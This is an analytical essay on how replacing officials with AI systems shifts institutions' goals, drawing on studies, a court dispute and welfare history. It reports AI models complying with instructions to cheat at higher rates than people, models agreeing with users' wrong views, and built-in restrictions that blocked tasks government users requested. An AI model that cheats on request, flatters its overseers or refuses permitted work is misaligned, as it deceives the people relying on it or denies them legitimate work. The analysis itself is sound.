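The average number of refusals is two in both cases. When officials hold the posts, a few usually refuse. Their refusals may not stop the order, but they give a journalist or a court something to find. The single model either complies at all 100 posts or refuses at all of them. Usually it complies, and there are no refusals for anyone outside to discover. On the rare occasions when it refuses, it blocks the order far more effectively than a few officials would.

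Real officials don't decide independently. They share training, watch each other and fear the same superiors. Suppose that half the time officials are so frightened that none of them would refuse anything, and the other half each has a 4% chance of refusing. The average chance that an official refuses is still 2%, but the chance that nobody refuses rises from 13% to about 51%. Superiors can also choose whom to ask, as Nixon did when he went down the chain of command to Bork.

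Copies of a model are not perfectly alike either, because they see different files and their output usually contains some randomness. If each copy independently had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that none would refuse would be 13% again. The actual chance is probably much closer to 98%, because the copies share their training and often their instructions. Anthropic says in its January 2026 guidance for its Claude models that errors can be "duplicated across conversations". Using models from several developers would help to the extent that those models really differ.

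The 2% is invented, and a model's true rate could be higher or lower than a person's. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and AI models followed instructions to cheat. Some participants wrote instructions for human or AI agents. In one task, the agent reported die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. In another, it declared income that was subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they were paid to comply, while four AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time.

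At those rates, an order that needed three people, acting independently, would get through without a refusal at most about 6% of the time. But the participants were strangers doing a small online task, with no careers at stake. Officials who could lose their jobs might well refuse less often. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were also all from 2024 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

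The effect of instructions may be a more lasting finding. A general reminder about fairness reduced compliance somewhat, but the most effective guardrail across the models was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's request. Someone in the institution can therefore raise or lower a model's refusal rate to some extent with one line of text, which nobody can do with 100 officials.

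In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But in the same document, Anthropic also asks Claude to keep "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior", because a model often has little information about the wider situation, cannot always check what it is told, and may be the target of deception. In a flagrant case, the first instruction should prevail. None of the eight replacements at the benefits office is flagrant, and a model asked to close incomplete claims would have no reason to refuse, and perhaps a person wouldn't either.

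A refusal is also less final when it comes from a machine. An official who refuses a request remembers it and may tell someone, but a review system will often accept another draft. Peterson's model accounts for these repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing review and doing lasting harm, someone who can make 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting the number of attempts per person lowers that chance, as does quickly reversing harmful decisions.

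### Why the office cannot simply go back

After the first replacement, the benefits office could return to the old arrangement in a week, because the people who used to do the work are still employed there. After some years without recruitment, many of them have left and the rest are out of practice. The forms, the training course and the informal advice that new colleagues used to get have gone too. The budget is now based on the lower wage bill, so bringing people back looks like new spending.

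Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates this idea with an institution whose human capacity shrinks with each cycle of crisis spending and delegation. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding that capacity would have to compete for money with the AI systems that already do the work, and a budget-minded institution will not pay for it. Simulated human capacity reaches the threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions and long-term problems get a guaranteed share of attention. These numbers come from assumed equations about a world around 2049, and he does not measure such a threshold in any real institution. The more modest claim that going back costs more the longer an institution waits does not depend on the simulation.

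Peterson's related result is that temporary pressure to modernise can leave behind workflows that later governments only partly undo, even if they would never have adopted them. Dedyaev's cases offer mixed evidence on this. In Michigan, it took nine years of litigation and legislation to reverse a single administrative decision to automate fraud findings. In Washington State, however, the legislature twice moved a system for young people leaving foster care towards more support, using ordinary laws passed four years apart.

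The Washington case shows that an institution can correct an automated system without going back to making decisions by hand. If the benefits office discovers that it grants only 70.5% of eligible claims, it can change a threshold the same afternoon, which is far quicker than retraining 100 officials. But to choose the new threshold, someone has to review a sample of refused claims and judge which ones the office should have granted, and the people who could do that with confidence no longer work at the counter.

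## Who sets the goal when an AI system does the work?

Several groups have a say in what an AI system does for an institution. Leaders choose its purpose and supplier. Designers inside the institution write its prompts and set its thresholds. A vendor usually trains the underlying model and keeps updating it. Training also gives the model tendencies that perhaps none of these people chose. Those tendencies and each group's decisions can all alter the operative goal, but some of the changes are much easier to see than others.

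| Source of the goal | What it controls | How a change happens | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political or corporate leaders | Priorities, budgets, choice of vendor | One instruction that covers every case | Staff who see the instruction |
| In-house designers | Prompts, thresholds, weights | An edit to the settings | Colleagues who review the edit |
| Vendors | Training, updates, terms of use | A new version or a new contract | Customers who test the system |
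| The model's trained dispositions | How it fills gaps in its instructions | A side effect of training | Possibly nobody, until a case goes wrong |

### Leaders and the ballast of the civil service

In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency reportedly wanted to replace many federal staff with AI. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, responded that the number and continuity of civil servants make them "ballast that resists institutional change". A president's order often has no real effect until officials change what they do, and career officials usually outlast presidents. If AI systems did the officials' work, a leader could make a welfare programme favour one group and disadvantage another "with a single prompt change".

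Schneier and Sanders accept that the same power could let a new government quickly carry out what its voters asked for. Officials who slow change hold back lawful reforms as much as abuses, so losing them matters most where courts and legislatures are weak. The essay doesn't measure how much officials slow change, and it somewhat overstates how easily governments' current AI could be redirected. It mentions over 2,000 AI projects that federal agencies were developing under President Biden, and it is hard to see how anyone could redirect all of those with one prompt. That becomes more plausible as an agency moves its work onto a single standardised system, which is also where most of the danger lies in Peterson's model.

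A leader may not have to spell out what he wants. Köbis and colleagues found that AI agents carried out far more requests to cheat than human agents did, and they also studied the people making the requests. In one experiment, 597 participants had ten rolls to report in the die-roll task. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others handed the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write down which number to report for each roll, and about half were when they chose example data to train the program on. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had similar results.

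Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that the dial made cheating feel less wrong, because people could get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. A director who would never write "refuse valid claims" might likewise be comfortable asking a system to maximise savings. The 15% figure probably overstates the effect, since anyone who moved the dial one notch away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, but the main pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported. The stakes were only a few cents, and participants had no manager watching them.

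Instructions in ordinary language, which is how people direct today's AI models, did not have the same effect. Participants said that about a quarter of their written instructions asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people, and in the tax task the difference was small. So leaders may ask for roughly the same things as before, with a larger change in how often they get them.

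### Designers and the choice of weights

Someone has to turn a leader's wish into the system's settings. The public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used the term "system-level bureaucracy" for an agency in which software makes the individual decisions, because the people who design the system then hold the discretion.

A well-documented example of such choices is the software described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), built by a team based mainly at Harvard. It scores AI laws and policies by how closely they match each of five aims: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Each score is a weighted sum. In the safety score, requirements to test AI systems count for 25% and protection for whistleblowers for 10%.

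Suppose a bill scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblowers. Together these scores contribute 22 points to its safety score (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.10). If the designers had swapped the two weights, the same scores would contribute 13 points, and a legislator comparing the same bill with a rival could reach a different conclusion.

Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the tool, and the experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. Incident reporting was a fairly minor theme in the safety policies the team analysed, but they gave it a weight of 15% because the experts thought it important. They published these judgement calls and invited users to disagree with them. A benefits agency's designers make similar decisions when they choose which claims to flag, but they need not tell anyone unless a law or a manager requires it.

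Designers don't fully control the result either. They usually direct a language model through standing instructions that apply to every request. When Köbis and colleagues moved their explicit ban on misreporting die rolls from the end of each user's request to those standing instructions, three of the four models went back to mostly complying with requests to cheat. A designer would therefore have to test whether an instruction works as intended.

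### What changes when the vendor changes

When a vendor offers an AI system to an agency that hasn't defined the task, the vendor has some influence over which problem the agency decides to solve. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies had sometimes introduced AI capabilities to federal agencies that had set no specific requirements for AI.

Carvão and colleagues also tested whether it matters which vendor an agency picks. They collected 91 mostly American policies on AI and related subjects, and built a reference tool that measures how close the wording of each policy is to 31 written criteria. Then they gave six commercial models the same criteria and prompt, and asked each to score policies from 0 to 100. Two were Chinese (Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and four were American (Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2).

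The models generally agreed on a policy's main subject but differed on how much it covered other subjects. For the AI part of a US defence bill, GPT-5.2 scored safety at 46, and Claude and Kimi both scored it at 43.75. DeepSeek scored national security at 38.75 and both competition and civil rights at zero. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Gemini and Grok both scored competition at 100, while Gemini scored industrial policy at 2.5 and Grok scored it at 0. The reference tool scored competition at 50 and industrial policy at 39.

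*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes how three chatbots interpreted a Biden administration rule on which countries could get access to powerful American AI. All three classified it as a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still identified mainly export controls. Grok put more than 70% of the weight on a single aim for nearly two-thirds of the policies in the dataset. An official who relied on Grok's summary of the rule might not learn that it included audits.

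The differences between the models are better evidence than the gap between the models and the reference tool. The tool measures similarity of wording, which tends to produce middling scores, mostly between 40 and 65. It also cannot tell whether a passage promotes something or restricts it. A competition lawyer might well think Gemini's scores of 100 and 2.5 describe the Digital Markets Act better than the tool's 50 and 39. Carvão and colleagues say their tool's more even scores don't make it superior.

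The article argues that the pattern is systematic because it also appeared in 883 more documents. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the prompt could still have affected the results, and the paper leaves a systematic test of different prompts to future work. The article groups Kimi with Grok and DeepSeek as models that ignore secondary aims, while the paper groups it with GPT-5.2 and Claude. The companies have since released newer models, so the particular scores are already out of date.

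Carvão and colleagues warn that a version update can change a model's behaviour even if an agency keeps the same vendor. Schneier and Sanders add that companies can alter the bias of their systems in ways that outsiders cannot see. An agency that replaced all its policy analysts overnight would expect its briefings to change and would probably read the next few carefully, but it might not do so after a software update.

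An institution can also choose a goal by choosing a vendor. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A department head choosing between two fraud detection systems could similarly buy the one that reported more fraud in a trial, without asking how many of its accusations were right.

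The study compares how models read documents, not what officials went on to decide, so none of this shows that a change of vendor has altered an agency's operative goal.

### Tendencies that nobody ordered

Vendors shape their models through training, but they don't choose every result. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, the oldest model they tested, mostly stopped cheating in the die-roll task after any of six kinds of warning, while the newer models mostly did not. They could not establish why, but they suggest that companies had optimised the newer models more strongly to please users, which would make the weaker response to warnings a side effect of a commercial aim.

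Language models' tendency to agree with users could matter a great deal inside an institution. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites 2023 research in which models agreed with users' stated views even when those views were wrong. If a manager asks such a model whether the stricter threshold she introduced is working, she is likely to hear that it is. The answer then repeats her own opinion but looks like an independent assessment.

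Training a statistical model to do well on average also means accepting worse performance in rare situations, often those of small groups, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The model may give no sign when it has reached such a case. Bureaucracies have a similar weakness because they also reduce complicated lives to a few categories, but a caseworker who finds that no category fits can at least see the person in front of her. If an agency relies on the model for these cases, people with ordinary problems may get better service and people with unusual ones worse service, even though nobody decided to favor the first group.

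### When a vendor and an agency disagree about the purpose

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after disagreeing over what the military could use AI for. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* traces the dispute to talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

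Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic either essential to national security or a risk to the military's supply chain if it did not give way. He set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

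Two courts have reached different results under different statutes. In August, a California court ruled for Anthropic and called the government's record "slim", according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026). The ruling still left the Pentagon free to switch from Claude to another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again in October, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to rehear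 the case.

The two sides disagreed about which lawful means the department could use and who should decide. Neither proposed changing the department's formal goal. The democratic argument for the department's position is that a vendor that can forbid lawful operations sets part of a country's military policy, and voters can remove a president but not a vendor. The argument for the vendor's position is that a surveillance programme run by people would need many analysts, some of whom might refuse or leak. If AI does the analysis, the vendor's terms may be one of the few remaining ways to object.

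Some of Anthropic's limits were promises in a contract, which a customer can break and argue about afterwards. Others were restrictions built into Claude, and the appeals court noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. A built-in restriction resembles an official's refusal, except that the vendor decided on it beforehand without seeing the case. It might protect the public from an abuse or block legitimate work that the vendor didn't foresee.

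A vendor's refusal is a rather weak veto, because a department needs only one other capable vendor that will accept its terms, just as Nixon needed only one willing official. A law that required every model to refuse improper orders would not depend on a single company. Anthropic's refusal did bring the question into open court, where judges and reporters could examine it, but most influence over an AI system's purpose gets no such attention.

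### Control through drafts and summaries

Officials who keep the final say can still lose control of a decision if someone else prepares it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes four things such models can do for policymakers: collect material, interpret it, combine it into a first overall view and draft text. Drafting is perhaps what they currently do best. All four happen before the official decides, and each affects the material in front of her.

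Niu describes the risk with two Latin terms. *Auctoritas* is the formal right to decide, and *potestas* is the practical capacity to govern by processing information. He argues that *potestas* can pass to whoever prepares the decisions while *auctoritas* stays where it was. His examples come from imperial China, where emperors held supreme authority but could not read everything sent to them from across a large empire.

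In the Qin case, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. He later had the last group prosecuted, and the rest learned that it was dangerous to tell the emperor the truth. Niu compares this to training that rewards a model for agreeing with people. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao wanted to frighten his rivals, which a training process doesn't have. But in both cases the person at the top stops hearing unwelcome facts.

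The Tang case is about who controls the flow of documents. After a major rebellion, emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the regular civil service could, so they used eunuchs of the inner court as messengers. Over time these eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine that arrived after he had approved a campaign came too late to affect that decision. Niu sees the same power in software that searches an archive and passes only the closest matches to a language model, since the user never sees what the software left out.

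In the Ming case, the founding emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep executive power for himself. This left the throne with more paperwork than one person could handle. Grand secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each document, and the emperor approved the suggestion or wrote his own reply in red ink. According to the official history Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

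The reason is mostly arithmetic, and it applies to a modern office too. Suppose an official receives 60 AI drafts in an eight-hour day. Checking a draft against the file takes 30 minutes, while reading and approving it without checking takes two. She can check 12 and has to approve the other 48 largely unchanged. If the system becomes more productive and sends her 120 drafts a day, she can check only 8, even though her formal authority is the same.

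The Chinese cases are better as illustrations of the mechanism than as evidence for it. The three passages that Niu quotes come from histories written under later dynasties, whose writers often blamed a dynasty's fall on wicked ministers and eunuchs. The Ming case also has a counterexample. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, left many documents unanswered and many posts unfilled for years, and his grand secretaries could do little about it because their drafts had no force without his approval.

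Ministers have always signed letters they did not write, and little is lost if the drafter shares the minister's purpose. But staff drafters bring different views to the work, and a minister can call one in and ask what is in the file. If one model drafts everything, any bias it has will appear in every draft, and the minister will have no draft with a different slant to compare them with.

### Fewer failures, or fewer that anyone hears about?

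Niu also looks for this pattern in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. He uses a United Nations index of online public services to measure how digital each government is, and takes failures from the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported cases in which AI caused harm or controversy. He relates each year's incidents to the previous year's index. He compares each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting national differences.

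Countries with more digital governments were less likely to have an incident in the database. A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident in a given year. Among countries with at least one recorded incident, however, the index did not predict the number of incidents per capita. Niu takes this as a sign that digital administrations may keep problems from reaching the public, without necessarily having fewer of them.

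The evidence for the first result is thin. It rests on 80 observations and is significant only at the 10% level. A second test was significant at the 5% level but could use only six countries. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the annual data contain less information than they seem to. More importantly, the database covers AI failures of all kinds, including those of private companies, and it isn't obvious why better online public services would hide a faulty chatbot or a self-driving car crash. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and says it cannot rule out that the more digital governments are simply safer.

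His more useful point, which doesn't depend on these data, is that the number of failures on record equals the number that occur multiplied by the share that become public. An outsider sees only the number on record.

| Failures that occur | Share that become public | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 |

If an agency had five recorded failures before automating and two afterwards, it may have prevented most of its errors, or it may be making as many as before, or twice as many, and recording fewer of them. Both explanations are plausible. Software can catch a missing document before it causes a wrongful refusal, but it can also answer complaints so smoothly that people give up, and it replaces staff who might have told a reporter.

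Niu points to automated welfare enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands, where harm built up for a long time with little public attention, although both governments scored very well on digital administration. These cases show that serious harm can escape public attention, but not how often it does, because they are known only through the scandals that exposed them. To find out how often it happens in a particular agency, someone would have to take a random sample of cases that nobody complained about and decide them again.

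## What happened when one kind of staff replaced another?

Institutions replaced one kind of employee with another long before AI could do office work. These cases show how changing staff can affect an institution's operative goal when people hold the jobs both before and after. They seldom isolate the effect of staffing, because an institution that changes its staff usually changes its rules or budget too.

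| Institution | Who left or lost influence | Who took over | What stayed on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| US family welfare, 1970s | Social workers | Eligibility clerks | The duty to support poor families with children |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, late 1970s | Intake clerks | Professional investigators | The ban on job discrimination |
| American YMCA, from the 1860s | Evangelical volunteers | Salaried secretaries | A Christian statement of purpose |
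| US Forest Service, from 1970 | Foresters | Biologists and other specialists | The duty to manage forests for several uses |
| Federal background checks, 1996 | Civil servants | A contractor | The duty to vet people for sensitive jobs |

### Social workers out, clerks in

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American cash programme for poor families. Congress created it in 1935, and the states ran it under federal rules. By 1980 it supported about 11 million people. For its first few decades, federal officials wanted professional social workers to run it at every level. A frontline worker was supposed to judge each family's needs, counsel the mother, and guide her through the other agencies that might help.

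Simon's *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983) describes how this ended. He had represented welfare recipients in Boston from 1979 to 1981. In 1972 the federal government ordered states to separate financial aid from social services. Nearly all the frontline workers who were, or hoped to become, social workers moved to services, where the jobs were more interesting. States gave the financial aid jobs titles such as "eligibility technician" and lowered the educational requirements. A Massachusetts official told Simon that his department was trying to replace "people who think like social workers" with "people who think like bank tellers". Higher up, the Nixon administration shrank the offices run by career social workers and expanded those run by managers.

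Most of the frontline welfare staff were women, and the new technicians did not need a degree, according to Bunk's *Hidden Casualties*. The split also led politicians to think the work was simple and easy to automate, which Bunk considers a mistake.

The phrase "social workers gave way to clerks" overstates how many caseworkers were trained social workers. By 1960, just 1.2% of caseworkers had finished the two-year master's degree in social work, and about one in ten had any graduate training in the field. Training was much more common among federal public assistance staff, 57% of whom had at least two years of graduate study in social work in 1950. Simon argues that the profession's ideas reached untrained caseworkers too. Their case files contained long and often very personal descriptions of each client, with thoughts on what might help her. In the 1970s this style disappeared abruptly,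 and the files came to look like business records.

### From moral judgement to missing documents

In the 1960s lawyers attacked the welfare system for prying. Under "man-in-the-house" rules, a mother could lose her benefits because of a sexual relationship, and welfare workers sometimes forced their way into homes at night to look for evidence. By 1979 the workers Simon dealt with had little interest in their clients' morals and wanted documents instead. Massachusetts had a list of thirty documents it might demand, and a typical applicant had to produce about half of them, which meant dealing with five or six other bureaucracies.

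One of his clients needed a recent letter from each of her four children's schools. She brought three because the fourth school's office was closed for August. When she delivered the last letter after the office reopened, her worker told her nothing could be done. She could have had her benefits back immediately by applying at another desk, but that desk belonged to a different unit and the worker didn't mention it.

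Following the state's handbook could also defeat the purpose of the rules it explained. To estimate monthly income, workers averaged a claimant's three latest weekly pay slips and multiplied by 4.3. Someone who earned $100 a week but worked only three weeks a month would have a real income of $300, but the handbook's method would give $430, making her grant $130 too low. In the case behind this example, the worker knew that the result violated the regulation but thought he had to follow the handbook.

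Some of the change was an improvement. Simon thinks claimants suffered less moralising, less invasion of privacy and less dependence on one person's favour. Clerks also found it harder to knowingly break the law by refusing benefits, as some Virginia officials had done under the old system. But claimants lost trust and personal attention, and many found the new system bewildering. They also lost some rule-breaking that had helped them. In a 1967 study in Wisconsin, workers admitted they didn't bother to enforce several rules that were hard on recipients.

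Simon has stronger evidence that the system changed how it treated claimants than that fewer eligible people got money. Around 1960, at most half of the eligible families in New York City received AFDC. Studies from 1975 and 1976 found participation rates of 87% and 74%. Simon credits most of the rise to legal aid, community groups and a weaker stigma, and says the administrative reforms may have replaced one way of keeping people out with another. He also warns that the statistics are ambiguous and that individual stories, which usually come from people with a grievance, may not be typical.

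### Was it the clerks?

The new clerks probably do not deserve credit for ending moral policing, because lawyers had already won that argument in court before the clerks arrived. The Supreme Court struck down a man-in-the-house rule in 1968, four years before the federal order to separate aid from services.

Federal penalties are also a strong rival explanation for the paperwork. From 1973 the federal government estimated how much each state overpaid and threatened to withhold money from states with high error rates. It had no such penalty for underpaying people or wrongly refusing them. In 1979 it announced that 14.9% of Massachusetts's payments were in error, which put nearly $5 million at risk. About two-fifths of this error rate came from missing proof that recipients had a Social Security number or had registered for a work programme. The state pulled every file and threatened to cut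 off anyone whose proof was missing, though federal reviewers had found that most of these errors were the department's fault. A trained social worker under that pressure might have asked for the same documents.

The error rate was a doubtful proxy. The share of AFDC cases with an error fell from 41% in 1973 to 25% in 1976, and one study attributed a third of the fall to simpler rules. Another study found that half of a later fall in overpayments came from giving each reviewer more cases, which left less time to find mistakes in each.

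Rules had also become more precise. A family could once keep a car it "needed", but later only one worth less than $1,500. Computers began calculating eligibility in the same period, so even this case involved some software. Simon treats all of these as overlapping trends and doesn't try to measure how much the change of staff contributed.

*Discretion in Social Welfare*, Handler's reply in the same volume of the *Yale Law Journal*, mostly accepts the description of the new system but has a much lower opinion of the old one. In Wisconsin, which Handler had studied, home visits were friendly and rather routine, and workers made little use of the special grants they could offer. In Virginia and many other places, officials turned applicants away, harassed them and threatened to take their children. In the big cities, offices were so overwhelmed that hardly anyone got individual attention. Handler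 blames the number of cases, public hostility to the "undeserving" poor, and the weak position of people who depend on an agency for food and rent, none of which professional staff would remove.

Simon and Handler disagree most sharply over whether the social workers' approach ever had a fair trial. Simon says it did not, while Handler says it did and that it led to serious and widespread abuse. The training figures partly support Simon, because almost nobody in the offices was a professional, so professionals can hardly be responsible for everything that happened there. But the same figures make it harder to believe that the professionals' departure transformed the front line. Handler also attributes most of the bad cases to the Reagan administration, which cannot be right for the Massachusetts campaign of 1979, because Reagan took office in 1981.

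Handler would keep fixed rules for the basic grant and let trained staff use their discretion for emergencies and special needs. He points out that England's extensive programme of discretionary payments never took more than about 5% or 6% of the country's public assistance budget.

Professional judgement did survive in the appeals process of the American welfare system. In 1970 the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that recipients were entitled to a hearing before they lost their benefits. *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* (Simon, 1990) describes how many states then hired lawyers to decide these appeals while turning frontline jobs into clerical ones. Claimants who appealed had a good chance of thoughtful attention, and often won. But agencies taught frontline workers not to treat a reversal as a precedent, so they could repeat the mistake with the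 next claimant, who might not appeal.

### Professionals in place of clerks

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission made the opposite change. Its clerks had taken in discrimination complaints with almost no room for judgement. They accepted many that the agency had no power to handle, and a large backlog built up. Norton, who headed the Commission from 1977 to 1981, describes her response in *Public Assistance, Post-New Deal Bureaucracy, and the Law*, another reply to Simon. She gave the intake interviews to professional investigators, who gathered the facts and available evidence at the start and sent people elsewhere if they needed a different service. Investigators then brought the two sides together and tried to negotiate a settlement.

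The law was the same one that clerks had been applying, but according to GAO, the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose from 11% to 50%, and the average payment rose from $1,400 to $3,400. In a test of the new procedures, a case took 44 days from filing to resolution.

The results still don't show what the investigators contributed, because the agency introduced face-to-face meetings and negotiation at the same time. Clerks following the new procedure might have achieved some of the improvement. A higher settlement rate also doesn't prove the settlements were fair, since an employer may pay a modest sum to end a weak complaint and a worker may accept too little for a strong one.

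Norton also gives an older example from New York City. In the early 1900s George Washington Plunkitt, a local party boss, would hurry to a fire in his district, find the family somewhere to stay and buy them clothes. By the early 1970s civil servants had taken over such work from party men. A fire chief filled in a form and told his dispatcher, who told the relocation department, or the Red Cross if it was after five o'clock. The family had to make its own appointment at a welfare centre to ask for money for clothes.

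Plunkitt helped people because he wanted their votes, and said so. Reformers brought in civil servants to end the favouritism and corruption that came with trading help for votes. This served the official purpose better in one respect, because help no longer depended on a politician's interest in a district, but a family whose home had burned down could wait longer for it.

### How the YMCA became less Christian

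The Young Men's Christian Association began in London in 1844 as an evangelical movement and soon spread to the United States. Its founding statement, the Paris Basis of 1855, commits it to bringing young men to Christ. American associations later reserved full membership for members of evangelical churches. Over the following decades, they put more into gymnasiums, classes and lodgings and eventually loosened the membership rule.

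Salaried secretaries gradually took over running the Young Men's Christian Associations from volunteers. *The changing Young Men's Christian Association* (1925), a series from the Young Men's Christian Association College, included one volume on the evangelical membership test and another on how the secretaries were becoming a profession.

The secretaries probably allowed the change more than they caused it. Unlike clergy, they had no strong doctrine of their own, and they answered to local boards. The associations needed fees from members, who could leave if they didn't like the programme. The aim of building character was also broad enough to justify almost any activity. Religious programmes were already declining before 1900. infed's *YMCA and the Development of Informal and Youth Work Education* (2024) reports that the movement's first historian considered the American associations "less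 spiritual" than others from the outset. If he was right, part of that difference predates the secretaries' profession.

In 1957 an editorial in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today complained that social work had displaced the YMCA's religious mission. The next year, someone inside the movement wrote in the magazine that the YMCA's founding texts still looked Christian, but that the thinking of its boards and staff raised doubts. Only a minority, mainly older secretaries, believed the YMCA had strayed. This is roughly what one would expect if each generation of recruits learned a little less of the original purpose from the one before. Others in the movement thought the founders had been too narrow, and a Jewish or Catholic member would have had good reason to agree.

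Two anecdotes about later YMCA hiring suggest that the choice of staff can settle questions of purpose that the founding statement, the Paris Basis, left open. First Things' *Keeping the “C” in the YMCA*, an opinion piece, describes a chaplain whose interviewers required him to be "affirming" on LGBTQ issues and never mentioned the Paris Basis. The Christian Century reports that a YMCA leader in Portland who wanted to restore the Christian element hired an ordained minister, the first chaplain there in decades.

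### New professions in the Forest Service

When Kaufman studied the Forest Service around 1960, trained foresters filled most of its important posts. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, then required federal agencies to draw on several sciences when planning projects. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 added similar requirements for forest plans. The Service hired wildlife biologists, hydrologists, archaeologists and other specialists to do this work. The duty it had had since 1960, to manage the forests for timber, water, wildlife, grazing and recreation, remained in force.

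The timber harvest eventually fell from about 12 billion board feet a year in the late 1980s to under 3 billion in 2000. Conservationists welcomed this, while many logging towns lost jobs. In 1993 Jack Ward Thomas became the first wildlife biologist to lead the Service.

The harvest was still high more than a decade after the biologists joined the agency, so their arrival alone does not explain its decline. It fell steeply after the government listed the northern spotted owl as a threatened species in 1990 and a federal judge, William Dwyer, blocked timber sales in the owl's habitat in 1991. Dwyer found that the government had systematically failed to obey wildlife laws. He blamed senior officials in the executive branch and specifically excused the scientists, foresters and rangers who did the work.

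The new staff may still have mattered, because someone had to collect the evidence about owls that the courts relied on. Some employees also objected publicly. In 1989 Jeff DeBonis, who planned timber sales in Oregon, founded an association of Forest Service employees who wanted the agency to give more weight to environmental protection. But the new laws that brought in the new professions also gave outsiders a way to sue, so we can't tell from this history what the staff would have achieved alone.

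### The same investigators under a new employer

In 1996 the US government turned the office that carried out most federal background checks into a private company, US Investigations Services (USIS). At first, many of the company's staff were former civil servants from that office, doing the same job as before.

USIS began as an employee-owned firm, and private investors later bought it. In 2014 the Justice Department accused the company of submitting at least 665,000 background checks between 2008 and 2012 without the quality review it had promised. According to the complaint, the company did this to meet revenue targets. The government needed to know whom it could trust with secrets, but it paid for completed files, which looked complete whether or not anyone had reviewed them.

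Blake Percival, a manager at USIS, sued in 2011 over the alleged practice. The company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments that it said the government owed it, and no court decided whether the accusations were true. If they were, pressure for revenue is a more likely cause than the investigators' values. But it allegedly began twelve years after the transfer, when the firm had new owners and many new staff. Civil servants can also cut corners when they have a backlog, so the case doesn't show that contractors are generally worse.

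### An experiment that held the social workers constant

None of these histories cleanly separates the effect of changing staff from the effects of the laws, budgets and opinions that changed around them. The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised experiment on welfare in Minneapolis, although it isolates the effect of dividing a job more than the effect of the kind of person who holds it.

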